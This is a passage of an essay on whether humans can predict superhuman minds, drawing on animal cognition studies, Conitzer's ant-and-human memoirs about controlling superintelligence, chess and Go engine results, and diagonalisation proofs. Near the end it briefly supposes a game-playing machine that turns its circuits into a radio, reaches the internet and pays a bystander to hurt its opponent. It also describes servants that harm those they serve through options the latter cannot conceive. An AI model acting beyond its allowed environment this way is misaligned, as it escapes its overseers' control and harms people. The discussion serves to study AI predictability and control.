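Twain died in 1910, before television, antibiotics and computers, and could not have predicted the 1990s. Vinge's point is that Twain could have understood the decade if someone had explained it to him after he arrived. The story is therefore about whether a visitor can understand a period once he is in it, which even a poor forecaster may be able to do.

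The second premise also depends heavily on the choice of animal. Vinge's 1998 estimate mentioned both a chimpanzee and a goldfish, though a chimpanzee's mind is much closer to ours. *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing* cites a good deal of research showing that chimpanzees understand the goals and even the intentions of others. We could expect to know something of what a superintelligence wanted if we compared to it as chimpanzees compare to us, but almost nothing if we compared to it as turtles do to us. Because nobody has a superintelligence to measure, the choice of animal largely determines the conclusion.

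### Understanding, imagining and predicting

The word "model" in the first premise covers three abilities. Suppose the owner of the pond is about to sell her house to a developer, who will fill the pond in. *Understanding her thoughts* would require the turtle to follow her reasons, which involve interest rates and a job in another city. *Imagining her options* would require it to know that a person can sell a house or fill in a pond, but not why anyone would. *Predicting her behaviour* requires only better-than-chance expectations about what she will do. The turtle may well have some of these, since pet turtles learn who feeds them and swim over when that person appears.

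People also have some of these abilities without the others. Babylonian astronomers could predict eclipses without understanding them. A general may understand exactly what the enemy wants and still lose because it never occurred to him that an army could cross the mountains.

The turtle cannot understand our thoughts, can imagine very few of our options, and can predict a little of our behaviour. The unpredictability thesis is about predicting behaviour, where the comparison is weakest.

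### How well do animals predict people?

In a post included in Finney and colleagues, the programmer Hal Finney examined the insect version of the analogy. He thought that insects probably understand nothing, so their failure to understand humans is weak evidence about creatures that do understand things. For a fairer comparison, he looked for something that insects do have. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to, so its inherited behaviour contains a working model of the world, whether or not the butterfly is conscious. Finney then asked how well this model handles people, judged in its own terms. In those terms a human is a large animal and a possible threat, so the butterfly flies away. He counted this as a success, since some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have even thrived in human company. He concluded that we might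 correctly predict some simple things about posthumans without coming close to following their thoughts.

But Finney's examples are all species that did well. Dodos showed little fear of the sailors who landed on Mauritius at the end of the sixteenth century, and were extinct within about a hundred years. Even the butterfly's success is limited. Flying away protects it from a child with a net but not from a farmer who ploughs up the meadow. Its model doesn't include farming, and ploughs have killed far more butterflies than nets have. Finney's reply refutes the claim that a lesser mind can predict nothing about a greater one, but it leaves open whether the lesser mind can predict what matters most to it.

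Experiments with cleverer animals give a more exact picture. The best known began in 2006, when John Marzluff, a wildlife scientist at the University of Washington, and his team wore a particular mask while trapping crows near Seattle. According to *Grudge-Holding Crows Pass on Their Anger to Family and Friends* (Castro, 2011), they caught 7 to 15 birds at each of five sites. The team put rings on the birds' legs and let them go. Over the following years, people walked around in that mask or a neutral one and recorded which crows scolded them with the harsh call crows direct at predators.

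Cornell, Marzluff and Pecoraro (2012), in *Social learning spreads knowledge about dangerous humans among American crows*, found that the trapped crows scolded the dangerous mask straight away. Crows that had never been trapped learned to scold it too, as did young birds whose parents scolded it. At one site, scolding doubled in frequency over five years and spread at least 1.2 kilometres from where it started. The team tested the other sites for only half a year, and Marzluff told the Taipei Times (2011) that 20 to 40 per cent of the crows there scolded. According to the University of Washington's *crows hold grudges against individual humans for up to 17 years*, 47 of the 53 crows Marzluff met on a later walk across the university campus scolded him, although the team had originally trapped only seven.

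Captive ravens did something similar in *Rapid Learning and Long-Term Memory for Dangerous Humans in Ravens (Corvus corax)*. After seeing a person in one mask carrying a dead raven, they scolded that mask more than a neutral one for four years, without any reminder. The same person wore both masks in each round of tests, so the birds must have been responding to the face and not to the person's build or walk.

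The crows had correctly learned that people differ and can be told apart by their faces. But for years they wrongly predicted that whoever wore the mask would be dangerous. The people who wore it on later walks did not trap any birds, and on campus they even handed out food. They wore it because scientists were studying the crows' memory, which no crow could have worked out. The error hardly matters to a crow, since scolding a harmless person does it little harm, but it would matter a good deal to a forecaster who had something to lose by being wrong.

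Dogs face a different problem when a person points at one of two cups with food hidden underneath. *Data from ManyDogs 1* (Espinosa, Hare and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest test of this, in which researchers at 20 sites in eight countries tested 704 dogs. They had complete results for 455, after excluding 235 that did not finish and 14 whose sessions went wrong. Each dog had eight turns in which the experimenter looked at it, said its name and "look!", and then pointed for two seconds. In another eight, the experimenter looked at the floor, cleared their throat and pointed in the same way. A further test with no pointing showed that the dogs were not simply smelling the food.

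The two kinds of turn were meant to separate prediction from understanding. If dogs understand that a person who points is trying to tell them something, they should do better when the person first makes eye contact and calls them, whereas these cues should make no difference if dogs have merely learned that food tends to be where hands point. In *ManyDogs 1* (2023), the dogs beat chance in both conditions. The ManyDogs Project's *ManyDogs Newsletter 1* (2024) adds that they followed the pointing only weakly in both. This pattern fits the simpler explanation, learned association, better, though weak performance in both conditions also makes a difference between them harder to detect. If that explanation is right, a dog can make a useful prediction about a human without knowing what the human is doing.

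The effect's size varies between studies. In *Striking global similarities in dog–human interactions*, dogs in Germany went to the right place 75.6 per cent of the time, compared with 58.6 per cent in Vanuatu, where the researchers could not rule out guessing. Both rates are modest for a species that has lived with people for many thousands of years.

Chimpanzees are much more closely related to us than dogs are, but they usually have trouble with this task. They will follow a person's gaze to food they can see, but when someone points at a closed container, they often fail to infer why. Researchers disagree about why dogs do better. *Reassessing shelter dogs’ use of human communicative cues* describes two explanations. Domestication may have changed dogs genetically, which would explain why wolves often do badly and foxes bred for tameness do well. Or each dog may learn what the gestures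 mean through long exposure to people.

On either explanation, the dogs' advantage came from contact with humans, over generations or over a lifetime, and general intelligence did not make up for a lack of contact. This counts against the assumption that a lesser mind's predictions get worse as the gap in intelligence widens. But it also gives defenders of the unpredictability thesis a better argument than the turtle does. Dogs and crows learned about people by living among them, whereas someone trying to predict what follows the transition has never met a superhuman mind, much as dodos in 1590 had not met people.

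### The reply from generality

In 1998, Hanson responded to the goldfish comparison by arguing that animals may fail to understand us for a reason that does not apply to us. He doubted that creatures form a single ranking in which none can understand another much further up. Theories of language, logic and computation all draw a sharp line between narrow systems and general ones, which can express a very wide range of claims and compute a very wide range of results. Humans crossed that line when they acquired language. A goldfish fails to understand us because it cannot understand anything abstract, not because we are so far above it. Hanson expected that any new concepts we needed to understand superhuman minds could be explained to us, and that we might well develop them ourselves.

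Some invented numbers make the disagreement easier to see. Suppose a turtle has an intelligence of 1, a human 100 and a superintelligence 10,000. One possible rule is that no mind can understand another that is more than fifty times as intelligent. Another is that any mind above 80 can understand any other, given time and a good explanation. Under both rules, the turtle cannot understand us, which is correct, but we could understand the superintelligence only under the second. The turtle's failure is therefore not evidence for either rule over the other, and neither is the failure of any other animal below 80. Deciding between the rules would require two minds that are both above 80 and very far apart in intelligence, and there is no such pair to examine yet.

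Sullivan based his version on the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and showed that one such machine can imitate any other, given a description of it. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out the same steps. Sullivan inferred that the difference between us and a superhuman mind is like the difference between an old computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and a newer one with 16 megabytes, which has about four thousand times as much memory but is the same kind of machine. A difference in kind would be like the one between any computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no reason except faith to believe that anything is above us in that way. He thought that even a being that found our hardest theorems obvious from birth would only have a head start in exploring the same territory. He acknowledged that if he was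 wrong, he might never find out.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the broader claim that people are "universal explainers", able to create new explanations for anything that can be explained. In his view, we can understand anything another mind can, and we can build computers to supply any speed or memory we lack. He thinks the idea that some things make sense but could never make sense to us amounts to a belief in the supernatural.

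If these arguments succeed, they undermine the second premise, because turtles are not universal in any sense. But the arguments concern what we could understand with enough help and time, as Twain could after leaving the time machine. They do not show that anyone can understand it beforehand. Turing's machine can imitate another machine only if it has that machine's description, and nobody has a description of a superhuman mind before the transition. Deutsch himself says that nobody can predict future discoveries, though he does not regard this as a limit on what people can understand.

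### Time, memory and missing concepts

Even with the description, universality leaves out how long the work would take. Kurzweil's higher estimate for one human brain is 10¹⁹ calculations per second. Someone doing one calculation per second with a pencil would need about 320 billion years, or 23 times the age of the universe, to work through one second of that brain's activity, and a superhuman mind would take longer. Sullivan accepted that some ideas could have too many parts for us to hold in memory, and he thought it possible that minds a thousand times faster than ours would overwhelm us.

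That is a serious objection to anyone who hopes to follow a superhuman mind's reasoning step by step. It doesn't rule out prediction, though, because the calculation was about an ordinary human mind, and we predict our friends from what they like and what they did last time, without working through even a second of their brain activity. The formal results about one system predicting another need separate treatment.

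Working through the steps of a mind is also different from understanding it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by looking up rules in a book, without knowing what any of it means. A person who executed a superhuman program on paper might likewise get the right answer without understanding why it was right. This objection applies less to Hanson and Deutsch than to Sullivan, because they rely on our ability to grasp explanations and not merely to follow rules.

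The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that there may be concepts humans cannot form, just as a rat cannot form some concepts that a monkey can, because human minds are also products of evolution. He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. He proposed that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. We know consciousness by looking inward and the brain by observing it from outside, and he argued that neither method could reveal what connects the two. He thought this property was natural and that another kind of mind might find it quite simple.

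McGinn's position is a real alternative to Deutsch's, but it is very hard to test. Nobody can give a convincing example of a concept that humans cannot have, because describing it well enough would mean largely grasping it. A problem that nobody has solved may be beyond us or just difficult. Deutsch can point to many concepts that people have acquired, such as infinity and curved space, but we would have examples like these even if other concepts were beyond us.

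Closure would impair prediction less than understanding. A driver who cannot tell red from green still knows when the other cars will stop, because the red lamp is always at the top. If a superhuman mind acted on a concept we could never form, we might still find a pattern in its actions that we could describe in our own terms. We would have trouble predicting its actions if they depended on that concept in a way that left no such pattern.

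### Ants with human servants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers how people could instruct a superintelligent AI. He suspects that it would have options that our concepts fit badly or not at all. He cannot give an example, because any option a human can describe is one a human has thought of, so he puts ants in our place and humans in the AI's. He supposes that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and that the humans do what the ants want according to the ants' own concepts. He also assumes that nobody enhances the ants' brains. He then writes seven short memoirs by these humans, each of whom serves under different rules.

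In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, but they never develop science, so when a disease kills the ants they don't know what to do. In the second, they get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on farms that cover much of the land and release them one at a time beside the ants, some of which die before the humans spear the anteaters. In the third, the humans study disease in their spare time but still do only the old tasks. In the fourth, they may only give information, and they tell the ants where food and predators are but cannot explain infection. In the fifth, they may act on what they know as long as the ants would recognize the action, so they steer infected ants away from the nest but may not make a drug against the fungus, and many colonies collapse.

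The humans have more freedom in the last two memoirs. In the sixth, they may do anything except alter the ant hill and a few other things that are sacred to ants. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect one species that doesn't know other planets exist. In the seventh, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants should travel at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop quickly. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want if they understood this much, because an ant that could understand the question would no longer be much like an ant.

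His subject is control, but the second memoir also bears on prediction. Suppose an ant expects humans to kill any anteater that comes near the colony. That forecast is right in both memoirs, so by Finney's test the ant's model of humans works well in both. Yet in one the humans protect the colony, and in the other they are the reason the anteaters keep coming. The ant cannot discover the difference by checking its forecasts more carefully, because it has no concept of a farm. This is a sharper version of the butterfly's problem with the plough. It is also a better argument for the unpredictability thesis than the turtle, because here the lesser mind predicts successfully and its success may still be worth little.

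Whether it applies to us depends on how broadly Hanson's reply holds. Three of the seven memoirs work only because ants cannot understand infection. People can understand it, just as we can understand anteater farms. In 1348 no one in Europe knew that a bacterium caused the plague, but a modern doctor could have explained the essentials to an intelligent merchant in an afternoon, and the merchant could have used them. If the servants in the fourth memoir had served medieval Europeans instead of ants, their advice would have saved many lives.

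Conitzer anticipates this reply under the heading "Not much further to go". He says it succeeds only if nothing important is fundamentally beyond what humans can learn, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. He suggests that quantum physics may already lie near our limits, since after a century we have made little progress towards an intuitive understanding of it. But this is an odd example, because physicists who admit that they have no intuitive picture of quantum theory still use it to calculate the magnetism of the electron, and the result agrees with measurement to about one part in a trillion. If our limits look like quantum physics, they restrict our understanding much more than our predictions. Hanson had cited the same field for his own side in 1998, pointing out how much people had learned about quantum computers in a few years.

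Conitzer also says that his argument is conditional. He chose ants because other people use them to illustrate superintelligence, and he thinks many AI safety researchers have something less extreme in mind, such as a system that is much faster than us or much better at engineering. His memoirs describe what would follow from a gap as large as the one between ants and humans, but they give no reason to think the gap will be that large.

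Part of his argument does not depend on such a gap, however. The merchant of 1348 could have understood antibiotics, but he would never have put them on a list of things that a very capable doctor might try. We can fail to think of an option in time even if we are fully able to understand it. As long as a superhuman mind is willing to explain itself honestly, we can learn about such options by listening for long enough, although a million decisions that each take an hour to explain would take 114 years of listening day and night. Before the transition, nobody can explain the options to forecasters, so they have to think of them unaided, and being able to understand them later does not help with that.

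## Why a stronger player's moves cannot be named in advance, though the result can

Nobody can yet test how well people predict a superhuman mind, but in chess people have played against stronger programs, and recorded the results, for almost thirty years. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. None of its programmers could have beaten Kasparov, and they could not have told a spectator where Deep Blue would move next, though they knew it would try to win.

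### The argument from copying

Vinge's principle is the claim that in a *rich domain*, one too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia that covers the theory of AI, supports it with a short argument about Deep Blue. Spelled out for an ordinary player called Ann, it runs:

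1. Suppose that Ann is weaker than Deep Blue but can name the move it would make in any position.
2. Whenever it is her turn in a game of her own, she works out what Deep Blue would do in her place and plays that.
3. Her moves are then exactly Deep Blue's moves, so she gets Deep Blue's results.
4. A player with Deep Blue's results is as strong as Deep Blue, which contradicts the first line.

*Therefore* Ann cannot name Deep Blue's move in every position.

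This argument is much firmer than the comparison with turtles because it assumes nothing about how minds work or how far apart they are. It does assume that anyone who knows the right action can carry it out. That holds in chess, where moving a bishop takes no skill, but a tennis spectator may predict where the champion will serve and still be unable to hit the serve. A superhuman mind might likewise do many things with machinery that only it has, and the argument doesn't show that we couldn't predict those.

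The domain must also be rich. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a far greater mind could only draw at noughts and crosses against a person who knows the basic strategies, because people can already play that game perfectly. The exact move can still be uncertain, since all nine opening moves lead to a draw and a perfect player may choose any of them, but no choice can turn out to be better than the human realized. Chess also becomes a simple domain near the end of a game. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, including the kings, and anyone can look up the result in published tables.

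The prediction must also arrive in time. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry objects that a person could carry out Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and so predict its moves exactly. As with working through a brain's activity by hand, this would take far too long. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone who examined one a second would need more than 1,100 years to find a move that took Deep Blue three minutes. With that much time, the person would name the right move but would also play as well as Deep Blue, so the principle still holds. The objection does suggest that Ann falls short of Deep Blue because she lacks its speed and patience, not because she lacks a concept that no human mind could form.

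Finally, Ann may not use the program itself, a condition Arbital words as "without machine aid". Chess cheats break this condition. They check what an engine (a chess-playing program) would play on a hidden phone and become as strong as the engine, just as the argument implies. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) studies a milder form of cheating, in which a player gets this help for only a few moves. The modeller in the unpredictability thesis may use any tool that exists, so a modeller today can use engines to predict Deep Blue very well. But nobody has a copy of a superhuman mind to run before the transition.

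### Guessing right most of the time

The argument shows only that Ann must make at least one wrong prediction. She may still be right very often, because many moves are easy to foresee. If Deep Blue has just lost its queen and can capture its opponent's queen in return, it will nearly always do so.

Suppose that Ann names the right move 95 per cent of the time and that her errors are independent of each other. In a game of 40 moves she makes two wrong guesses on average, and the chance that she makes none is

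0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13,

or about one game in eight. What the wrong guesses cost her depends on what she would play instead. If each of her choices was exactly as good as Deep Blue's, she would match its results without predicting it reliably at all. If one of them loses her queen, 95 per cent accuracy will not save the game.

Differences in strength can consist of very small errors. Chess organizations measure strength with the Elo rating, on which a master has about 2200 points and a world-class player about 2700. In a model fitted to tournament games from 2006 to 2009, players at 2700 lose about 0.057 of a pawn per move, as judged by an engine, and players at 2200 about 0.088. The difference of about 0.03 of a pawn is too small to notice in a single move, but over 40 moves it adds up to about one and a quarter pawns, which is often enough to decide a game. So a weaker player could make sensible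 moves throughout, agree with the stronger player about most of them, and still lose most of the games.

The computer scientists Regan and Haworth, in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, judge human moves against an engine that they run at such depth that it plays far better than any person. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, a set of slides on the method, shows how it can expose cheats. From a player's rating, the model calculates a probability for each legal move, as if the player rolled a thousand-sided die with the likelier moves painted on more of the sides. Adding up the probabilities for the engine's first choice in each position gives the number of times an honest player should agree with it. Suppose the model expects agreement on half of 200 moves. The standard deviation is then

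√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7,

and a player who agrees on 130 moves is more than four standard deviations above expectation. If the moves were independent, an honest player would do that less than once in 50,000 attempts. (They are not quite independent, so the method includes a correction.) The test works because honest players agree with the engine often, but not as often as the engine's own moves would.

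Agreement is a rougher measure than it looks. When the engine Rybka rated two moves equal, players chose the one it listed first almost 60 per cent of the time, according to slides also titled *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*. The slides suggest that the engine had usually rated the first move higher early in its search, before deeper calculation made the two equal. People seem to favour some of the same moves that the engine favours early on, so they can predict its choice a little better than the value of the moves would explain.

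Stronger players cannot always name the moves of weaker ones, either. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) limited how many moves ahead the engine Stockfish could look, then tested how often it picked the move a human had made. Of the versions tested, the one that looked furthest ahead, at depth 15, matched human moves best, and the version at depth 1 did better than the one at depth 5. Versions that win about as often as a human of a given level do not make the same moves as that human.

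A chess program can become harder to predict as it gets weaker. *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a paper on chess-playing language models, explains that Stockfish's lower skill settings choose inferior moves at random, more often at the lower levels. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* reports 100,000 games between engines in which the sequence from move 15 to move 20 almost never repeated. The variety was equivalent to 98,262 equally likely sequences. Nobody could have named those moves in advance, but nobody can predict the roll of a die either, and a die has no intelligence. We can therefore infer unpredictable moves from greater intelligence, but not the reverse.

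The best-known surprising move by a machine comes from Go, a board game with simple rules and far more possible positions than chess. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. At move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly have considered playing at that stage, and some commentators at first thought it was a mistake. According to the developers, AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in ten thousand. AlphaGo won the game. Two games later, Lee found a move that AlphaGo had rated about as unlikely, and the program played badly from then on and lost. The two moves show that both stronger and weaker players can surprise their opponents.

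### Less sure of the move, more sure of the result

As a chess program improves, an observer becomes less able to predict its next move and more confident that it will win. Arbital calls this *Vingean uncertainty*. Deep Blue's programmers could no longer predict its moves once they had made it a better player than themselves, but they knew what the moves were for because they had written the rule it used to choose them.

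Ratings put a number on the second half of this. If D is one player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For equal players, D is 0 and E is 0.5. A lead of 100 points raises E to 0.64. At 400 points the power of ten is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or 0.91. At 800 points E is 1/1.01, or 0.99. The formula contains nothing about moves, so someone who has never seen a chessboard could use it.

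*Mixture of Masters* gives a rating of at least 3,200 for Stockfish at full strength. Hindustan Times' *Total Chess 2026* (2026) reports that Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, has fallen to 2805.6. At 3,200, Stockfish would lead him by about 394 points. The formula then gives it an expected score of 0.91, which means Carlsen would draw 18 of 100 games if he won none. That estimate is almost certainly too generous to him. Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster, runs several versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero on his home computers. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), he wrote that even a version trained for handicap games would win every ordinary game against any human, though it might give up a draw in many thousands. If the engine gave up one draw in 5,000 games, its expected score would be 0.9999, and by the formula its lead would be 1,600 points.

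The two figures differ so much because engines get their ratings mostly from playing other engines. *Mixture of Masters* warns that these ratings depend on the hardware, the version and the time allowed, and treats them as approximate. Both figures imply that the stronger player will almost always win, so an observer can predict the winner without knowing which figure is more accurate.

Although a game consists only of moves, a person can be uncertain about each move and still be confident about the result. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary second opponent, RandomBlue. Suppose Ann assigns a 60 per cent probability to Deep Blue moving a knight, 30 per cent to a rook, and 10 per cent to a pawn. Every turn, RandomBlue chooses at random among the same moves, using Ann's probabilities for Deep Blue. Ann is exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, yet she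 expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a good chance against RandomBlue.

Now suppose the pawn moves. If Deep Blue moved it, Ann should conclude that the move is better than she thought, because Deep Blue compared it with the others and rated it highest. Her own prospects are therefore worse than she believed. If RandomBlue moved it, she learns only which move was picked at random. She still has reason to think the pawn move is inferior, so her prospects have improved.

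Ann's probabilities for the next move therefore leave out what she knows about how Deep Blue chooses. Arbital attributes this gap to her limited ability to calculate. If she could follow every line of play to the end, she would see where each move led. Since she cannot, knowing that Deep Blue chooses good moves is more useful to her than any list of moves she could write down.

Assigning well-calibrated probabilities to the moves is also easier than it sounds. In a position with 20 legal moves, someone who gives each a 5 per cent chance will be well calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 will be played. But those probabilities barely help to predict which one. A forecast that Deep Blue will beat Ann is much more informative and still very likely to be correct.

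Vinge assumes that a modeller cannot represent a smarter mind, and that all important prediction depends on representing it. If representing a chess program means naming its moves, the first premise is true of chess but the second is false, because the most important fact about a game is who wins, and we can predict that without naming the moves.

### Starting without a piece

The rating formula assumes that the two sides start level. Skill does not make up for a bad enough starting position. Chess players have long tested this with *odds* games, in which the stronger side removes one of its own pieces before the first move. Recent matches against Leela show how much material it takes to cancel a superhuman advantage in skill.

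The first notable opponent was the Czech grandmaster David Navara, who played Leela in March 2024 with the engine starting without a knight. Leela had scored 505 points from 551 blitz games without its queen's knight, according to earlier results collected by the grandmaster Matthew Sadler. But Navara won six games, lost two and drew two. For the next match that December, the developers used a network trained specially for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's, won one game, lost six and drew seven.

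Elite players then did no better in blitz at the usual online speed of three minutes per side plus two seconds per move. A forum thread by Blass (2025), *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, includes Kaufman's report that Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost 8½–½ without winning a game. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura lost 14–2 when Leela gave up a knight and 9½–4½ when it gave up a rook, a more valuable piece. Nakamura had expected the rook to make more of a difference.

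In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player who could beat a version of Leela that starts without its queen while its opponent starts without a knight. Most players would regard the engine's position as hopeless. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports more than 400 games at three minutes plus one second per move, against grandmasters, international masters (the title below grandmaster) and one other player of that strength. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, finished ahead, by 20 points to 14, and even he had a losing score on his first day. The games the engine lost lasted more than 70 moves on average.

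In *Queen for Knight challenge*, the programmer Whittington (2026) objected that such games prove little because people playing at that speed make blunders they would otherwise avoid. Kaufman partly agreed, and expected the engine's rating to be several hundred points lower in slow games. Humans do fare better in slow games. In January 2025, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played eight games against Leela, which started without a knight, with an hour per side plus 30 seconds per move. He won two, lost one and drew five.

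The best test at a slow speed took place in Jerusalem that November, with 90 minutes per side plus 30 seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the results of 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, a total of 22 points, against players with an average rating of 2166. Turning the rating formula round gives its lead over them:

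D = 400 × log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 155,

so without a rook it played like someone with a rating of about 2321. In blitz against members of the world's top 50, it had scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses with the same handicap, which corresponds to 2909. The people who had hours to think were weaker players than those who had minutes, yet thinking time was worth about 600 points to the human side.

These numbers help us estimate roughly when we can no longer be confident that the stronger player will win. Kaufman estimated from the Jerusalem games that in slow chess, a player rated about 2400 would score half the points against Leela without a rook, and a player rated about 2600 would do the same against Leela without a knight. If the rating formula holds for odds games, Carlsen, at 2806, should score 0.91 points per slow game against Leela without a rook and 0.77 without a knight. But in blitz, Leela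 should be the favorite even without a rook, because its performance rating with that handicap was 2909, against which Carlsen should score only about 0.36.

These results call for some caution because Kaufman runs the programs and reports most of the results himself. However, the games are public on the chess site Lichess, and the Jerusalem event offered prize money to make sure people tried. Most of its rook-odds players were aged 12 to 23, so their ratings may have lagged behind their real strength. If so, Leela did better than it appears from the figures.

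The humans who won in the Jerusalem games traded pieces until they reached simple endgames in which an extra rook is decisive. Leela won by keeping the board complicated until people who had played well for hours overlooked something. Nobody beat it in these games with less than 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with more than 90 per cent. In terms of Vinge's principle, the humans won when they could make the domain less rich.

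The matches also show how forecasts can fail. Anyone could predict that extra material would help the human, but nobody knew how much was enough until they tried it. For decades, strong players considered it obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any machine in a slow game, and they were wrong. Leela Chess Zero's early post *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* estimated a Lichess rating of about 2250 for the version that gives up its queen for a knight. Kaufman's estimate in 2026 was about 2800. The first figure is for a slower kind of game, so not all of the difference is progress, but few people had expected the engine to come so far.

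### Options that nobody listed

Someone who has just learned the rules of chess cannot predict the plans that a strong program will find. But they can be sure that a bishop that starts on a white square will never stand on a black one, because the rules forbid it. They can also be fairly sure that the program will not knock over the board when it is losing, because an ordinary program has no robotic arm to do it with.

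Arbital's entry *Cognitive uncontainability* uses the term for agents whose possible strategies we cannot all foresee by thinking about what we would do in their place. Greater intelligence is the usual cause, but a program that is worse than people overall may also surprise them by searching possibilities they neglect. In Arbital's view, most anecdotes about surprising behaviour by AI programs are of this second kind.

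The novice's prediction about the bishop follows from the rules of chess, while the one about the board depends on a fact about the machine. To show how the second could fail, Arbital returns to noughts and crosses, where no amount of intelligence beats a competent human. Suppose the machine playing could use its own circuits as a radio, reach the internet, and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the opponent in the face. The rules of the game are as simple as before, but the machine now has options outside them. We can be confident that it will stay within the game only if we know what it is connected to and whether it would try to leave.

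*Strong* cognitive uncontainability goes further. The agent uses facts we do not know, so we could not recognize its plan as good even if we saw it. Arbital's example is somebody in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. Running cold river water over the walls would make sense to that person, but a drawing of an air conditioner would not, because it depends on the fact that a gas becomes colder when it expands, which nobody had discovered yet. The merchant of 1348 was in the same position with antibiotics.

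Chess cannot test this stronger kind, because its rules contain every fact that bears on the game, and Ann knows them as well as Deep Blue does. Deep Blue is only better at working out what follows from them. Someone forecasting the period after the transition may know fewer of the relevant facts than the smarter minds do and also be worse at working out what follows from them. Successful predictions about chess are evidence only about the second disadvantage.

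### From chess to history

Vinge's principle also applies outside games, because a person who could predict every decision of a superhuman mind, and had the means to carry those decisions out, could do as well as that mind. The mildest version of the unpredictability thesis, that nobody can foresee the exact actions, is therefore about as secure as a claim on this subject can be. Confidence about the result is harder to carry over from chess, because it depends on several features of the game that history lacks.

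One is a known goal. Deep Blue's programmers gave it the aim of winning, and an observer who is wrong about the aim will be wrong about the result. If a program with an 800-point lead were trying to lose, its expected score would fall from 0.99 to something near 0. An observer who is 70 per cent sure that the program wants to win, and otherwise thinks it wants to lose, should expect a score of about

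0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70.

Making the program stronger cannot raise this figure much above 0.70, because the observer's confidence in the result is limited by their confidence about the program's goal. How well one can infer a superhuman mind's goals is a separate question.

A chess game also has only three possible results, and one side's win is the other's loss. Predicting that the stronger player will get what it wants therefore settles the weaker player's result too. Predicting that a superhuman mind will get what it wants may leave us knowing very little about what will happen to people, since such a mind could achieve its aims in a world where they flourish or in one where they have died out.

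Chess also has fixed rules, which no discovery by a player can change. The laws of physics are fixed too, but laws such as those on property and contracts can change, and technology keeps making new actions possible.

Ratings come from results. Kaufman's programs had played more than a million games by December 2025, and it took many of them to estimate what an extra rook is worth. A player who has never finished a game has no rating, so the formula has no rating difference, D, to use. AlphaGo was almost in that situation in early 2016. It had beaten one professional, the European champion Fan Hui, who was much weaker than Lee Sedol. Lee knew the goal and rules of Go as well as anyone, but he misjudged which player was stronger. After studying the Fan Hui games, he predicted that he would win his match against AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1, and he lost it 4–1.

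## Mathematical limits on predicting a more complex system

Lee misjudged AlphaGo partly because he had seen few of its games. Seeing more of them would not have helped if no system can predict one more complex than itself. Mathematicians have proved several theorems that resemble this claim, and most of the proofs use the same trick.

### A sequence that defeats its predictor

A *predictor* is a computer program that guesses each bit (0 or 1) in a sequence from the bits before it. For any predictor, somebody can construct a sequence that it always gets wrong. At each step, they work out what the predictor would guess and write down the opposite. Mathematicians call this method *diagonalisation*, after an argument that Georg Cantor used in 1891 to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

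Suppose the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. At the start neither bit has appeared, so it guesses 0, and the sequence begins with 1. Now 1 is more common, so it guesses 1, and the next bit is 0. That makes a tie, so it guesses 0, and the next bit is 1. The result is

1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

The majority predictor gets every bit wrong in a sequence that a small child could continue. Another predictor, which starts with 0 and then always guesses the opposite of the last bit, gets every bit of that sequence right after the first. But it is wrong every time about the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1, …, which the majority predictor gets right from the second bit onwards.

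Stating probabilities does not help. Shane Legg explains why in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006). The person constructing the sequence can always choose the bit that the predictor considers less likely. If the predictor gives a probability *q* of at least one half to a bit that does not appear, its Brier score is *q*², which is at least 0.25. A predictor facing such a sequence therefore cannot do better than a forecaster who answers "50 per cent" every time. This means the strongest reading of the unpredictability thesis is provably true of some sequences.

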